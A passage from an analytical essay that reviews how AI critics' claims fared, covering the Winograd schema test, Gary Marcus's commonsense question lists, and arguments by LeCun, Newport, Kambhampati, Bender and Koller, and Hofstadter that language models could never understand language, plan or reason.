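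GPT-3's case is less clear because the paper gives no score for it on unreleased schemas. Davis wrote another 60 schemas in 2015 and never published them. They would have been a good check, but the paper reports no model's results on them.

Kocijan and colleagues focus mostly on fine-tuning. They think a model trained on thousands of pronoun problems may "know" that small objects fit into large containers when it resolves a pronoun, but be unable to use this fact for anything else. That is a reasonable worry about RoBERTa. They also say that a model with a hundred billion parameters, trained on half a trillion words and then fine-tuned on pronoun problems, can learn enough linguistic patterns to solve the trophy sentence. No system in their table fits this description. GPT-3 was that large but scored 88.3% without fine-tuning, and RoBERTa was fine-tuned but far smaller.

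GPT-3's result also complicates their statement that Hofstadter and the others "all turned out to be correct". Hofstadter and Weld had expected researchers to build tricks for this particular test. Kocijan's BERT system, partly such an effort, scored 72.5%. GPT-2 scored almost as high with no special preparation, and GPT-3 scored far higher. The critics were right that models would solve the test without convincing its authors that machines understood language, but wrong to expect its narrowness to be the main reason, because a model trained to predict text in general came close to the human score.

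The 2012 paper called it "wildly implausible" that statistical properties of the words could tell a program how to answer Winograd's original example, in which town councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared, or advocated, violence. Either language models solve such sentences by statistics alone and that judgment was wrong, or they have learned something about why councils refuse permits. Davis and Morgenstern now take the first view, and say that success on these sentences "is not even progress toward solving the larger problem". This is hard to reconcile with their explanation of the test's design at the start of the same paper, which says that a score significantly above 50% means that a program "is accomplishing something significant by way of understanding".

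Davis and Morgenstern reinterpreted the test. In 2012 they had thought a machine without understanding was very unlikely to pass, and in 2022 they thought one had. They had some grounds for this besides the score, including Elazar's experiments and the failures on explanations. They also acknowledged that they had been wrong and credited the people who had been right. But they already knew the argument they later used. In 2012 they had rejected another possible test, reading distorted numbers, because a program might match people by learning from an enormous database, and the task was too limited to support a general conclusion. They had thought Winograd schemas were broad enough to avoid this objection.

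### What they proposed next

Kocijan and colleagues now doubt that any benchmark made of many "bite-sized" examples of one simple task can adequately test commonsense reasoning, because developers may always be able to train a system on similar examples. Someone who holds this view can dismiss a high score on the next such benchmark without contradicting themselves, because they said in advance that it would mean little.

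They suggest larger tasks instead. For example, a system might read a long text and answer open-ended questions about it in its own words, or follow someone's instructions for a job it has never done before. They also suggest having a person question the system interactively to test how deep its understanding goes. They advise testers to ask about concrete events, such as someone knocking a pot off a counter, because AI systems at the time did worse on these than on abstract subjects such as machine consciousness.

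These tests would be harder to game, but they bring back the problem Levesque had tried to avoid. Judges can disagree about free-form answers, just as they can about a Turing test transcript. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) raises a similar difficulty with asking systems to explain their answers to Winograd schemas. Offering a choice of explanations makes the questions even harder to write, and free-form explanations would probably add ambiguity and make marking harder.

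Kocijan and colleagues gave no passing score or date for any of their proposals, and did not say what they would conclude if a system succeeded. Ordinary chatbots now routinely answer questions about long documents and follow unfamiliar instructions, but without a passing score, nobody can tell whether this meets the new condition.

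## What became of Gary Marcus's lists of questions that language models got wrong?

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, two of the five authors who declared the Winograd test inadequate in 2022, had earlier published questions that language models got wrong. Marcus tested GPT-2 on the first set, and in August 2020 he and Davis reported how GPT-3 did on a second. By 2023, GPT-4 had correctly answered all 15 questions that one tester tried. Marcus maintained that newer models fix individual errors but still have no reliable picture of how the world works. In 2020 he had not said what he would conclude if a model got the questions right. In 2022 he set a condition, but worded it so narrowly that it may never apply.

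### Trophies, cookies and grape juice

Marcus published *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* in the online magazine The Gradient in January 2020. He treated GPT-2 as a test case in an old dispute about the mind. Nativists, including Marcus, think people are born with some mental structure, such as a basic grasp of objects, while empiricists, following John Locke, think nearly everything comes from experience. GPT-2 started with almost no built-in knowledge and learned from 40 gigabytes of text, so Marcus thought its abilities would show how far Locke's approach could go.

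He praised its fluency, then gave it the beginnings of simple sentences to complete:

- Someone puts two trophies on a table and adds another. GPT-2 gave the total as five.
- Someone puts one cookie on each of four plates. GPT-2 counted 24 cookies.
- Someone grew up in Mykonos. GPT-2 said this person spoke fluent Creole, although it had chosen sensible languages for Athens, Rome and Shanghai.

Other questions were about where objects were, what caused what, and what happens to people who drink acid. On a pilot benchmark Marcus presented in December 2019, GPT-2 scored about 20.6%. He concluded that Locke's hypothesis had failed "so far", and that it was time "to consider investing in different approaches". A month later, in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), he proposed a hybrid system that would reason with explicit knowledge and models of the world.

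Marcus and Davis tested GPT-3 for *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an article in MIT Technology Review. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their prompts. In one, a thirsty person with a cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into some cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3's solution was to cut the door in half with a table saw. In a third, a lawyer's suit is stained, and GPT-3's continuation had the lawyer wear a bathing suit to court.

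Marcus and Davis admitted that GPT-3 got the juice question right when they reworded it as a multiple-choice question. They objected that nobody can know in advance which wording will work. They concluded that more data makes a model more fluent but "does not make for trustworthy intelligence".

The article discussed only a few of about 80 prompts. Marcus and Davis designed the prompts to be difficult, tried them first on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped those it answered reasonably. Their results therefore don't show how often GPT-3 failed on ordinary questions.

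### Who asked the questions again?

In *My Bet* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander gave a newer version of GPT-3 nine of Marcus's questions that GPT-2 had failed and six that the original GPT-3 had failed. Davis and Marcus responded with a larger comparison, *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022). The forum post *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* (2023) reported GPT-4's answers to Alexander's 15 questions.

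| Tester and date | Model | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus and Davis, August 2020 | GPT-3 | About 80 prompts, 157 runs | 71 right, 16 flawed, 70 wrong |
| Alexander, June 2022 | Newer GPT-3 | 9 that GPT-2 had failed | 5 to 7 right |
| Alexander, June 2022 | Newer GPT-3 | 6 that GPT-3 had failed | 4.5 right |
| Davis and Marcus, June 2022 | Newer GPT-3 | 80 prompts | 40 right, 8 flawed, 32 wrong |
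| Forum post, 2023 | GPT-4 | Alexander's 15 | 15 right |

Alexander marked the answers himself and gave a range of scores for the first set because some answers were debatable. For instance, GPT-3 wrote that someone who grew up in Trenton, New Jersey, spoke fluent Spanish. Marcus had counted that answer as a mistake when GPT-2 gave it, but Alexander pointed out that Americans rarely tell each other they are fluent in English. GPT-3 still sent the lawyer to court in a bathing suit, but its answer now treated this as inappropriate, so Alexander gave it half credit.

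Davis and Marcus marked more strictly, counting an answer as a success only if it had no errors of content and no significant errors of style. In one question, a restaurant customer had soup but no spoon. GPT-3 suggested asking the waiter for a spoon or, failing that, a fork or a straw, and they marked the answer as a failure because of the fork. By their count, GPT-3's success rate had risen only from 45% to 50%.

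They also objected that Alexander had retested only the questions that a model had got wrong, so he could find improvement but not decline. For example, when asked how many frogs are on a log if two of six leave and three join, GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020 but answered five in 2022.

This is a serious objection to Alexander's second comparison. If a model's answers vary at random and it is right half the time, it will get about half of the questions it failed right on a second try, without having improved. A score of 4.5 out of 6 is not much better than that. His first comparison is stronger, because GPT-2 had scored only about 20% on Marcus's pilot benchmark, and Marcus accepted that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2. But the rise from 45% to 50% is also weak evidence of stagnation. Eighty questions are too few to measure a modest improvement, and Davis and Marcus noticed that bizarre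 answers had become much rarer, which their scale didn't capture.

GPT-4 is very unlikely to have got all 15 questions right by chance, since a model with a 50% chance on each would do so about once in 33,000 attempts. The tester judged the answers, which were published in full. The tester realized afterwards that Alexander's 15 questions did not include all of Marcus's prompts. The full set of 80 would have been a better test.

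### Could the models have learned the answers?

The questions had been public for years by then, and OpenAI did not disclose its training data. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) raised the suspicion that OpenAI was correcting failures that critics had published. GPT-3 had earlier rambled when asked to explain a meaningless correlation involving Donald Trump's tweets, but it now replied every time that there was no known reason for the correlation. A general improvement in the model could also have caused this change.

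Alexander tried a similar question alongside each of Marcus's and found no sign that OpenAI had added the originals by hand. In the discussion of GPT-4's results, one reader strongly suspected that OpenAI had included Marcus's questions in the training data. Another replied that copying the web would not help much, because the pages quoted GPT-3's wrong answers without giving better ones. That was not quite right, since Marcus and Davis had explained how to get the table through the doorway and Alexander had printed several correct answers. A third reworded a couple of the questions and reported that GPT-4 did just as well, which is weak evidence against memorization.

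### What Marcus had actually forecast

In the two 2020 articles, Marcus mostly described what current models got wrong and what he thought the mistakes revealed. He did not predict in either article that a bigger model would still fail the same questions. His conclusion about data and trustworthy intelligence comes closest to saying that larger models would not fix the mistakes, but it is a general claim, and a model can answer the juice question correctly without refuting it.

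Marcus became more specific in June 2022, when he forecast in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* that he and Davis would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day of getting access to GPT-4. He allowed that breaking the model might take three paragraphs instead of one. On Christmas Day 2022, in *What to Expect When You’re Expecting … GPT-4*, he predicted that GPT-4 would solve "many of the individual specific items used in prior benchmarks" but still make mistakes, especially in longer and more complex scenarios.

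GPT-4's perfect score on Marcus's old questions was therefore close to what he had forecast. He had distinguished individual errors from the underlying problem before GPT-4 got that score, but he had not done so as clearly in 2020, when he presented the errors as evidence against the method.

Marcus also made two statements in June 2022 about what would change his mind. The first concerned his claim that language models have a built-in difficulty understanding people and physical things, unless developers combine them with symbolic systems. "If that ever changes, I can retire," he wrote. He gave no test for whether it had changed.

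The second came after the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked for tasks that GPT-10 would still do badly without new ideas. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus promised to post a video admitting he was wrong if GPT-10 could read whole novels, watch whole movies, and answer subtle questions about the characters and their motives. He set no date or passing score, but he required GPT-10 to be "just like GPT-3, no extra bells and whistles, just bigger".

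Developers have not kept to that recipe. They have trained models such as o3 to reason at length before answering, and many models can now use other software. Marcus may therefore never owe the video, however well these systems understand films. The condition about method was reasonable for a claim about scaling alone, but it leaves open what he would conclude if a system that combines scaling with other methods succeeded.

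Marcus put the chance that AI needed a paradigm shift at 90%, and the chance that it would need symbol manipulation at 80%. Symbol manipulation means applying explicit rules to explicit pieces of information, as an ordinary computer program does. He put the chance of reaching AGI just by scaling up existing kinds of neural network below 20%. These estimates are much clearer than his other statements, but nobody can score them until AGI exists.

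### The charge that one list follows another

Alexander described a cycle in which a company releases an impressive model, Marcus finds simple tasks it fails and argues that they require real intelligence, a bigger model then does those tasks, and Marcus finds slightly harder ones. Alexander added in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* that Marcus could not name any kind of reasoning problem that larger models would never solve. He also asked a five-year-old the same questions. She scored 73% and GPT-3 scored 63%, a difference of one and a half questions out of 15. He argued from this that a mind can make silly mistakes without lacking some special component for modeling the world.

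Benjamin Todd (2025) began *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* with the GPT-2 questions, then argued that Marcus had gone beyond moving to harder tasks and was now criticizing weaknesses that AI had already overcome. *How AI's critics end up serving the AIs* accuses Marcus and other critics of changing what they mean by "intelligent" so that they can dismiss each new system.

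Marcus denies that he has moved the goalposts. He says that he and Davis set them out in their 2019 book *Rebooting AI*, which went to press before they had heard of GPT-2. In *Gaslighting and reality in AI*, he still attributed the mistakes to the same central flaw, a lack of models of how events unfold over time. He has a good case that he has been consistent, since world models and reliability appear throughout his writing from 2020 to 2025. But he never said how few mistakes, on what range of questions, would satisfy him, so other people can't tell how close a model is to meeting his standard.

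He also says that other people have come round to his view. His main example is Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Facebook, who in 2019 attributed GPT-2's errors to its lack of training on numbers. By 2022, LeCun was arguing that scale alone would probably not be enough. Marcus also cites the paper on BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models. The paper, which has 442 authors, says that some of the weaknesses it found would require new approaches. Other researchers therefore shared his doubts about scaling, but they did not necessarily all accept his explanation or his preference for symbolic methods.

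Alexander conceded an important part of Marcus's argument. Giving the chatbot ELIZA a better memory of where it was in a conversation would stop one kind of silly mistake, but ELIZA would still have nothing like human intelligence. So a critic can reasonably point to a new mistake after developers have fixed an old one.

Marcus had used the old mistakes as evidence. If GPT-2's failure to count trophies was a reason to doubt that a system could learn about the world from text, then a similar system's success is a reason to doubt it less. The reduction in doubt may be small, particularly if the model might have seen the question before. But Marcus described the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-3 as "zero qualitative change", while continuing to cite new errors as support for his view. The psychologist Steven Pinker's position was more symmetrical. He doubted that each new model would avoid the last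 one's blunders, but said that even if it did, this would not show that the model was approaching AGI. Anyone who holds that view should also be cautious about treating the blunders as strong evidence that a model is not approaching AGI.

### The Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025, Marcus found a new example in a study by researchers at Apple: the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move eight discs, the player moves the top seven out of the way, moves the largest, and puts the seven back on top. Each extra disc therefore slightly more than doubles the minimum number of moves, from 127 for seven to 255 for eight.

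Marcus wrote in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* that Claude solved the seven-disc version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle less than 80% of the time and almost never solved the eight-disc version. A version of OpenAI's o3-mini did no better. Marcus found this especially embarrassing because programs that solve the puzzle are freely available on the web. He concluded that models like these had only a remote chance of reaching AGI.

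Occasional slips don't fully explain such a sharp drop. If a model made independent mistakes at a constant rate, doubling the number of moves would roughly square its success rate, so 70% with seven discs would become about 49% with eight. Iman Mirzadeh, one of Apple's researchers, told Marcus that giving models the procedure to follow had not helped. But a model may also cut a long list of moves short, which is a different failure from not understanding the procedure.

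Marcus acknowledged an objection to the Apple study, that many people also fail with eight discs. He replied that AGI should combine human adaptability with a computer's reliability. This standard differs from the one behind his 2020 questions, which most adults would find easy. But he had adopted it before the study, arguing in June 2022 that AGI should do better than people at things they do badly, such as arithmetic.

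One reader said in the comments that Gemini 2.5 Flash had given a correct solution and working code for eight discs. Another said they had seen a chatbot solve nine, though only outside busy hours. These informal reports don't outweigh Apple's measurements, but they suggest that the result depended on the model and how people used it.

It also matters whether a model lists the moves itself or writes a program to find them. A useful assistant could do either, but Marcus counts the program as outside symbolic help, and he had written in 2022 that success by a half-symbolic hybrid would be a "moral victory" for the approach he favors. He can therefore treat both a model's failure without code and its success with code as support for his view, and only a language model that succeeds without symbolic help would count against it.

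His more general claim is easier to test. Since 1998 he has argued that neural networks work well on problems like those in their training data but tend to fail on different ones. GPT-6 Astra's success on the unpublished ARC-AGI-3 games, even with the Standard harness, is harder to reconcile with this claim than correct answers about grape juice are. Marcus could still be right if OpenAI trained Astra on many similar games, but outsiders cannot check whether it did.

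### His wider forecasting record

Many of Marcus's dated forecasts came true. He correctly predicted in December 2022 that GPT-4 would still invent facts, make errors that were hard to anticipate, and fall short of AGI, and in March 2024 that OpenAI would not release GPT-5 that year. In January 2025, in *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, he was highly confident that AGI would not arrive by the end of the year, although Elon Musk had guessed that AI would be smarter than any one person by about then.

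Marcus also expected companies to hype AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) throughout 2025, but thought the agents would be unreliable except possibly in very narrow uses. Newport, in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, largely agrees. He describes ChatGPT Agent spending 14 minutes failing to choose a value from a menu on a real estate website. He also says that other kinds of work got no equivalent of the programming agents Claude Code and Codex, but programming is itself a fairly large exception to Marcus's prediction.

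Marcus deserves partial credit for forecasting in 2022 that just making language models bigger would eventually bring diminishing returns. He considered this confirmed by comments from industry insiders in late 2024, and GPT-4.5's score of about 10% on the first ARC test is consistent with it. But developers found another way to make progress, so it did not slow down. In his review of 2024, Marcus said that his seven main predictions, which included no massive advance, were "pretty much right on the money", with a "possible asterisk" for o3. o3 raised the ARC score so much that December that it was a large exception to his prediction.

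Marcus admitted several wrong predictions in the same review. He said he had been "flat out wrong about investors", because he had doubted that OpenAI would raise another large round of funding. He had also overstated how disillusioned people would be with AI in 2024, and AI-generated misinformation had done less damage so far than he had feared.

Many of Marcus's successful forecasts were that a known problem would continue. Such predictions are usually safe, and they give little information about how fast the problem is shrinking. Before GPT-5 came out, he republished his GPT-4 forecasts in *What to expect when you're expecting*, openly replacing "GPT-4" with "GPT-5" and trimming a few lines. He had accepted by then that newer models made fewer mistakes, but the forecasts contained no error rates for him to revise.

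## What happened to claims that language models could never do something in principle?

Marcus's lists recorded mistakes that particular models had made. Other critics argued that language models could never do certain things, however large they became, because of what they are, such as programs trained only on text. One clear success refutes such a claim, provided people agree on which systems it covered. Yann LeCun, Cal Newport, Subbarao Kambhampati, and Emily Bender with Alexander Koller all made claims of this kind between 2020 and 2024. Models later did much of what their arguments seemed to rule out, but none of these critics is known to have retracted a claim. Douglas Hofstadter, who had claimed less, changed his mind the most.

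### The object on the table

In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued on the Lex Fridman Podcast that nobody could make a machine intelligent from text alone, because text contains only a tiny part of what people know about the world. For example, it is obvious that if you push a table, an object on it will move too. "There's no text in the world, I believe, that explains this," he said, and a machine trained on text, even "your GPT 5000", was "never gonna learn about this".

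LeCun did not share Marcus's view that machines needed built-in knowledge of objects. He thought babies and cats learned about objects mostly by watching, and he wanted to train machines on video. His claim was therefore about text as a source of knowledge, and its method clause required the model to learn from text alone.

People who later asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 the question got the right answer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used the prediction in *Situational Awareness* (2024) as an example of skeptics underestimating language models, and wrote that GPT-4 reasoned about physical interactions easily.

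A model trained on the public transcript of LeCun's interview could simply repeat his answer, because he says there that the object will move with the table. This is a good reason not to use his exact question on newer models, but it is a poor explanation for the early successes. According to OpenAI, nearly all of GPT-4's training data dated from before October 2021, several months before the interview, though a small amount was more recent. A better test would change the details so that the answer changes too. For example, a ball on a skateboard may roll off when someone pushes the board, and a plate may stay put when someone whips away the tablecloth.

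GPT-4 is also an imperfect counterexample to LeCun's claim because OpenAI trained it on images as well as text. The first version of ChatGPT handled only text, so it better fits his condition that the model be trained on text alone.

LeCun wrongly assumed that a model can learn only what some text explains. He was probably right that people seldom write down what happens to an object on a table when the table is pushed, but they often write about drinks on trays, luggage on carts and passengers on trains. A model predicts such passages better if it learns the pattern behind them, even if no author states it.

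One correct answer does not refute his wider claim that text alone is not enough for human-level intelligence. His later statements are about that claim, not the table. Business Insider's *Chatbots like ChatGPT aren't as smart as dogs or cats yet* (2023) reports that in June 2023 he told a conference in Paris that systems like ChatGPT were not as smart as a dog or a cat, and that they were limited because developers trained them only on text. IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* quotes a numerical version of the argument, in which a person would need half a million years to read the text that trains a modern language model, but a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours has taken in about as much data through vision. This is good evidence that children learn differently, but weaker evidence that text is insufficient, because much of what a child sees from one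 second to the next is repetition.

LeCun did once tie AGI to a measurable result. In late 2023 he and several colleagues published GAIA, a set of questions that are simple for people but require several steps, such as finding a fact on a particular website. Gizmodo reported that people got 92% of them right, while GPT-4 equipped with tools got no more than 30% of the easiest ones and none of the hardest. The researchers wrote that AGI's advent "hinges on" a system matching the average person's robustness on such questions. In 2025 the software company H2O.ai reported that its agent had scored about 75%. The researchers' condition made success on GAIA necessary for AGI but not sufficient, so LeCun could accept a much higher score without changing his mind.

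In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy quoted him as calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has consistently argued, since at least 2016, that machines need internal models of the world to predict the consequences of their actions. But he had chosen the table as a case that no text-trained model could handle, and when models did handle it, he should have become somewhat less sure that text can teach so little.

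### What a model gains by writing things down

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, based his claim on how language models compute. In March 2024 he summarized his New Yorker article, which argued that planning requires people to simulate the future. His examples came from tests of GPT-4 at Microsoft Research. The researchers asked the model to change one number on the left side of 7×4 + 8×8 = 92 so that the total became 106, and it confidently gave a wrong answer. When they asked for a poem whose last line was its first line in reverse, GPT-4 began with "I heard his voice across the crowd", so the last line had to be "Crowd the across voice his heard I."

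Newport concluded that language models would never be able to plan. He called their architectures "static and feedforward, incapable of recurrence or iteration", and wrote that making the models bigger or training them more intensely would not help.

This description is accurate for a single token. A language model is a stack of layers. Text enters at the bottom, each layer does some calculation and passes the result up, and the top layer assigns a probability to every possible next token. Nothing travels back down, and a hard question goes through as many layers as an easy one.

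To write a whole answer, though, the model repeats this process. It adds each new token to the text it has already read and runs the longer text through all the layers to get the next one. A reader pointed this out in the comments under Newport's post. If the model writes out its working, the equation becomes a series of easy steps:

- The total has to rise from 92 to 106, which is 14 more.
- Fourteen is two more sevens.
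- So the 4 becomes a 6, and 42 + 64 = 106.

A model that has to name the new number immediately must do all of this in one pass, but if it writes out the steps, it gets another pass for every token and can look back at the 14 instead of working it out again. The intermediate text therefore provides extra computation and a form of memory. It also lets the model try things out, such as writing a first line for the poem, finding that the reverse is nonsense, and looking for one that reads the same both ways, like "Love is all and all is love."

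LeCun has made an argument similar to Newport's. He told Newsweek, as quoted in Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models*, that a model uses "a fixed amount of computation to produce a token". He compared this to the fast, intuitive thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1, and concluded that the model does not reason. The premise is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a model can do more computation by producing more tokens.

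In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal studied an idealized version of the networks behind language models and proved that intermediate text enlarges the class of problems such a network can solve. If the number of steps can grow polynomially with the problem's length (as its square or cube, for example), the network can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. They proved that suitable settings for the network exist, not that training will find them. But Newport's claim was about what the architecture makes impossible, so only the existence of such settings matters here.

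The loop mostly refutes Newport rather than turning the model into a different system. GPT-4 already produced its answers one token at a time when he wrote, so developers did not need to add a loop later. Researchers had also been getting better answers since 2022 by having models reason step by step. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, differed mainly in its training. OpenAI introduced it as a "new large language model" that it had trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to reason at length before answering. Newport had said that more intense training would not help.

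His defense would be stronger if o1 contained a separate planning program, because he expected such hybrids to be able to plan. OpenAI has not disclosed enough to rule this out, and Chollet likewise thought o3 was a different kind of system from an ordinary language model. A similar question comes up whenever developers build something around a model. In May 2024 LeCun told the Financial Times that language models could not reason or plan hierarchically and lacked persistent memory. A reader commenting on Slashdot's *Meta AI Chief Says Large Language Models Will Not Reach Human Intelligence* (2024) replied that saving the conversation and resubmitting it with each prompt provides the memory, and that few AI products are a bare language model. Even if a claim about the bare model is true, people may learn little from it about the products they will use.

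Another of Newport's readers thought that planning through text would be "terribly inefficient" compared with connecting a language model to a dedicated planner. The objection is reasonable, and conventional planning programs still need much less computation for the puzzles they can handle, but it implies that the model can plan.

### Can a model stack blocks?

Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, had a test with a long record of scores, which LeCun and Newport lacked. He and his students built the benchmark, PlanBench, in 2022 and titled their first paper on it *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan*.

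Its best-known puzzles come from Blocksworld, a standard exercise in AI. Some blocks stand on a table, singly or in stacks, and a robot hand can move one block at a time, as long as nothing is on top of it. The solver has to list the moves that produce a required arrangement. Suppose C is on top of A, B is on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A solver who takes C off A and then puts A on B will have to undo that last move, because B has to go on C first. The right plan is to put C on the table, then B on C, then A on B. Puzzles like this are trivial for planning programs and easy for most people.

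GPT-4 solved about 35% of the 600 Blocksworld problems, but almost none of them in a disguised version called Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the rules and changes the words. Picking up a block might become "attack", for example, and stacking it "overcome". The disguise makes no difference to a planning program. Kambhampati took the drop as evidence that language models recall plans resembling ones they have read rather than work them out. In a February 2024 position paper, *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, he and his colleagues wrote that auto-regressive language models (those that produce one token after another) "cannot, by themselves, do planning or self-verification". They recommended having a language model propose plans and a separate program check them.

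When OpenAI released a preview of o1 that September, Kambhampati's group tested it within days. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary Blocksworld problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. On larger problems that needed at least 20 moves, its score fell to about 24%, and it often produced plans for problems that had no solution. The group called the result a "quantum improvement", but said o1 was still far from saturating the benchmark.

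The new paper, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, presented o1 as a new kind of model, a "large reasoning model" (LRM). If o1 is not a language model, its score does not contradict the claim that language models can't plan.

Kambhampati's group introduced this distinction along with the result. In February, they had drawn a different one, between a language model working by itself and one whose plans an outside program checks. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, o1 worked by itself, producing one token after another, so it belonged to the group that supposedly could not plan. The new category has some scientific merit, because training a model to reason by rewarding successful attempts differs from training it only to predict text. OpenAI also marketed o1 as the start of a new series. But the February paper's "cannot" was a strong claim, and readers had no way of knowing that it would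 not apply to the next model. Kambhampati reinterpreted the result, but he also measured it promptly and published the number that counted most against his claim.

Models have improved since then. In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp tested models on problems from a recent international planning competition, which are harder than the standard Blocksworld set. GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA, a strong conventional planner. It did worse when the researchers disguised the words in the problems, but the drop was smaller than those reported for earlier models. Half of Kambhampati's original diagnosis therefore holds up. Language models still depend on familiar words more than a planner should, but this no longer prevents them from planning.

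His group has since studied the intermediate text itself. In experiments published in 2025, they trained some small models on mazes paired with written records of how a search program solves them, and others on mazes paired with records from different mazes. The models trained on mismatched records did about as well as the others, and sometimes better. A model's written working may therefore not be a faithful account of how it reaches its answer. This does not show that the answer is wrong or that the extra passes are useless, and the models tested were far smaller than commercial ones.

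### The octopus and the bear

The linguists Bender and Koller made a claim that is harder to test. They argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on linguistic form "has a priori no way to learn meaning". They defined form as the marks and sounds of a language, and meaning as the relation between an expression and what the speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language.

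They illustrated this with a story. Two people, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages over an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in their messages, but it has never seen the islands. Eventually it cuts the cable and pretends to be one of the two. Bender and Koller thought it might get away with small talk, since a reply such as "Cool idea!" suits many messages. But when the other person is being attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus cannot give useful advice because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

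The paper's appendix contains GPT-2's replies to a plea for help from someone who is being chased by a bear and has only sticks for defense, and its attempts to complete "Three plus five equals". The advice was useless and the arithmetic was unreliable. Later that year, the independent researcher Gwern Branwen tried both prompts on GPT-3, which had also learned only from text, and published the results in *GPT-3 Nonfiction*. GPT-3 could do the sums and gave relevant advice about the bear.

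These outputs contradict the end of the story, in which an octopus that knows only form reveals its lack of understanding, but they do not contradict the claim about meaning. If meaning is by definition a relation between words and something outside them, and a model has access only to words, then no answer it gives can prove that it has learned the relation. Bender and Koller can consistently say that GPT-3 gave good advice about bears without knowing what a bear is. But the claim then predicts very little about what language models will be able to do, so GPT-2's failures were not evidence for it either. Bender and Koller had included those failures to show that the bear example was realistic, which makes sense only if they expected a lack of meaning to show up in the answers.

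Their critics mostly dispute the definition. They say a model might learn much of what words mean from how words relate to one another, since people also get much of their knowledge of distant countries or dead people from text. In a 2022 survey of language researchers by Julian Michael and colleagues, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some nontrivial sense.

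Bender and Koller had also restricted their claim in advance. They wrote that a system might learn meaning if its training included something besides form, such as images paired with the words. Their claim therefore does not cover models that learn from pictures, or from tasks on which they succeed or fail. Bender still makes the argument about chatbots in *The AI Con* (2025), written with the sociologist Alex Hanna, although most chatbots now learn from more than text.

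### Egypt crosses the Golden Gate Bridge

Hofstadter, who had warned in 2011 that researchers would solve Winograd schemas by brute force, published his own test of a language model in The Economist in 2022. *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter* printed nine absurd questions that he and his colleague David Bender had asked GPT-3. They asked when Egypt had been transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and it answered October 13, 2017. It also said that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast. Hofstadter called GPT-3 "cluelessly clueless", because it did not know that it had no idea what it was saying, and wrote that it had no concepts behind its words.

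Some readers objected that nobody had told GPT-3 it could reject a question. *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* shows how GPT-3 responded when it could answer nonsense with "Yo be real". It gave that reply to a question about the first undersea tunnel from Madagascar to Africa, and correctly answered a normal question about Barack Obama's parents. But it also gave the reply to a sensible question about the size of the house where the writer Lysander Spooner grew up. Ernest Davis got similarly mixed results. GPT-3 dismissed a question about the prophet Amos's pet lobster, but it failed to answer whether anyone in Minneapolis played the clarinet, and it confirmed the wrong date for a solar eclipse in Buffalo. So GPT-3 could tell some nonsense from sense, though not reliably, and Hofstadter's nine exchanges had made it look less capable than it was.

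He had allowed that networks combining language with vision, hearing and physical action might eventually form flexible concepts and recognize absurd questions. He thought machine consciousness was at least decades away, but added, "please don't hold me to this", and admitted that his record of predictions was not impressive. He did not name any result that would change his mind.

About a year later, Hofstadter changed his view anyway. In a 2023 interview with the game designer Amy Jo Kim, he said it was traumatic when "some of your most core beliefs about the world start collapsing". He had expected machines to take hundreds of years to come close to human thought, and now feared that they would soon eclipse people. He said he would never have thought that deep thinking could come out of a network in which signals travel in only one direction, and he took his surprise as a sign that he had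 been naive. The same feature of language models led Newport to say in 2024 that they could never plan.

Hofstadter still criticized what language models wrote. That July, he complained in The Atlantic that a passage GPT-4 had written in his name about why he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach* sounded nothing like him and got his reasons wrong. But he no longer treated such faults as proof that there was no understanding behind the words.

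He deserves credit for saying plainly which of his assumptions had been wrong, without first redefining intelligence or language models. It is harder to say whether he changed his mind by the right amount, because he gave no probabilities in 2022 or 2023. The explanation in this section also suggests that the assumption he gave up was only partly mistaken, since a model that writes a long answer does not work in only one direction.

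## Did written bets make forecasters keep to their conditions?

Apart from Kapor and Kurzweil, the forecasters discussed so far worded their own conditions and decided for themselves whether a model had met them. A bettor has less freedom, because an opponent must accept the wording beforehand and has good reason to challenge excuses afterwards. Five wagers from 2022 to 2024 concerned image models, economics exams, the International Mathematical Olympiad, a list of seven milestones and a list of ten tasks. In the image, Olympiad and milestone wagers, every loser conceded, two of them years before the deadline. Of those losers, only Paul Christiano had written down how losing would change his view of AI.

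### Five pictures for a hundred dollars

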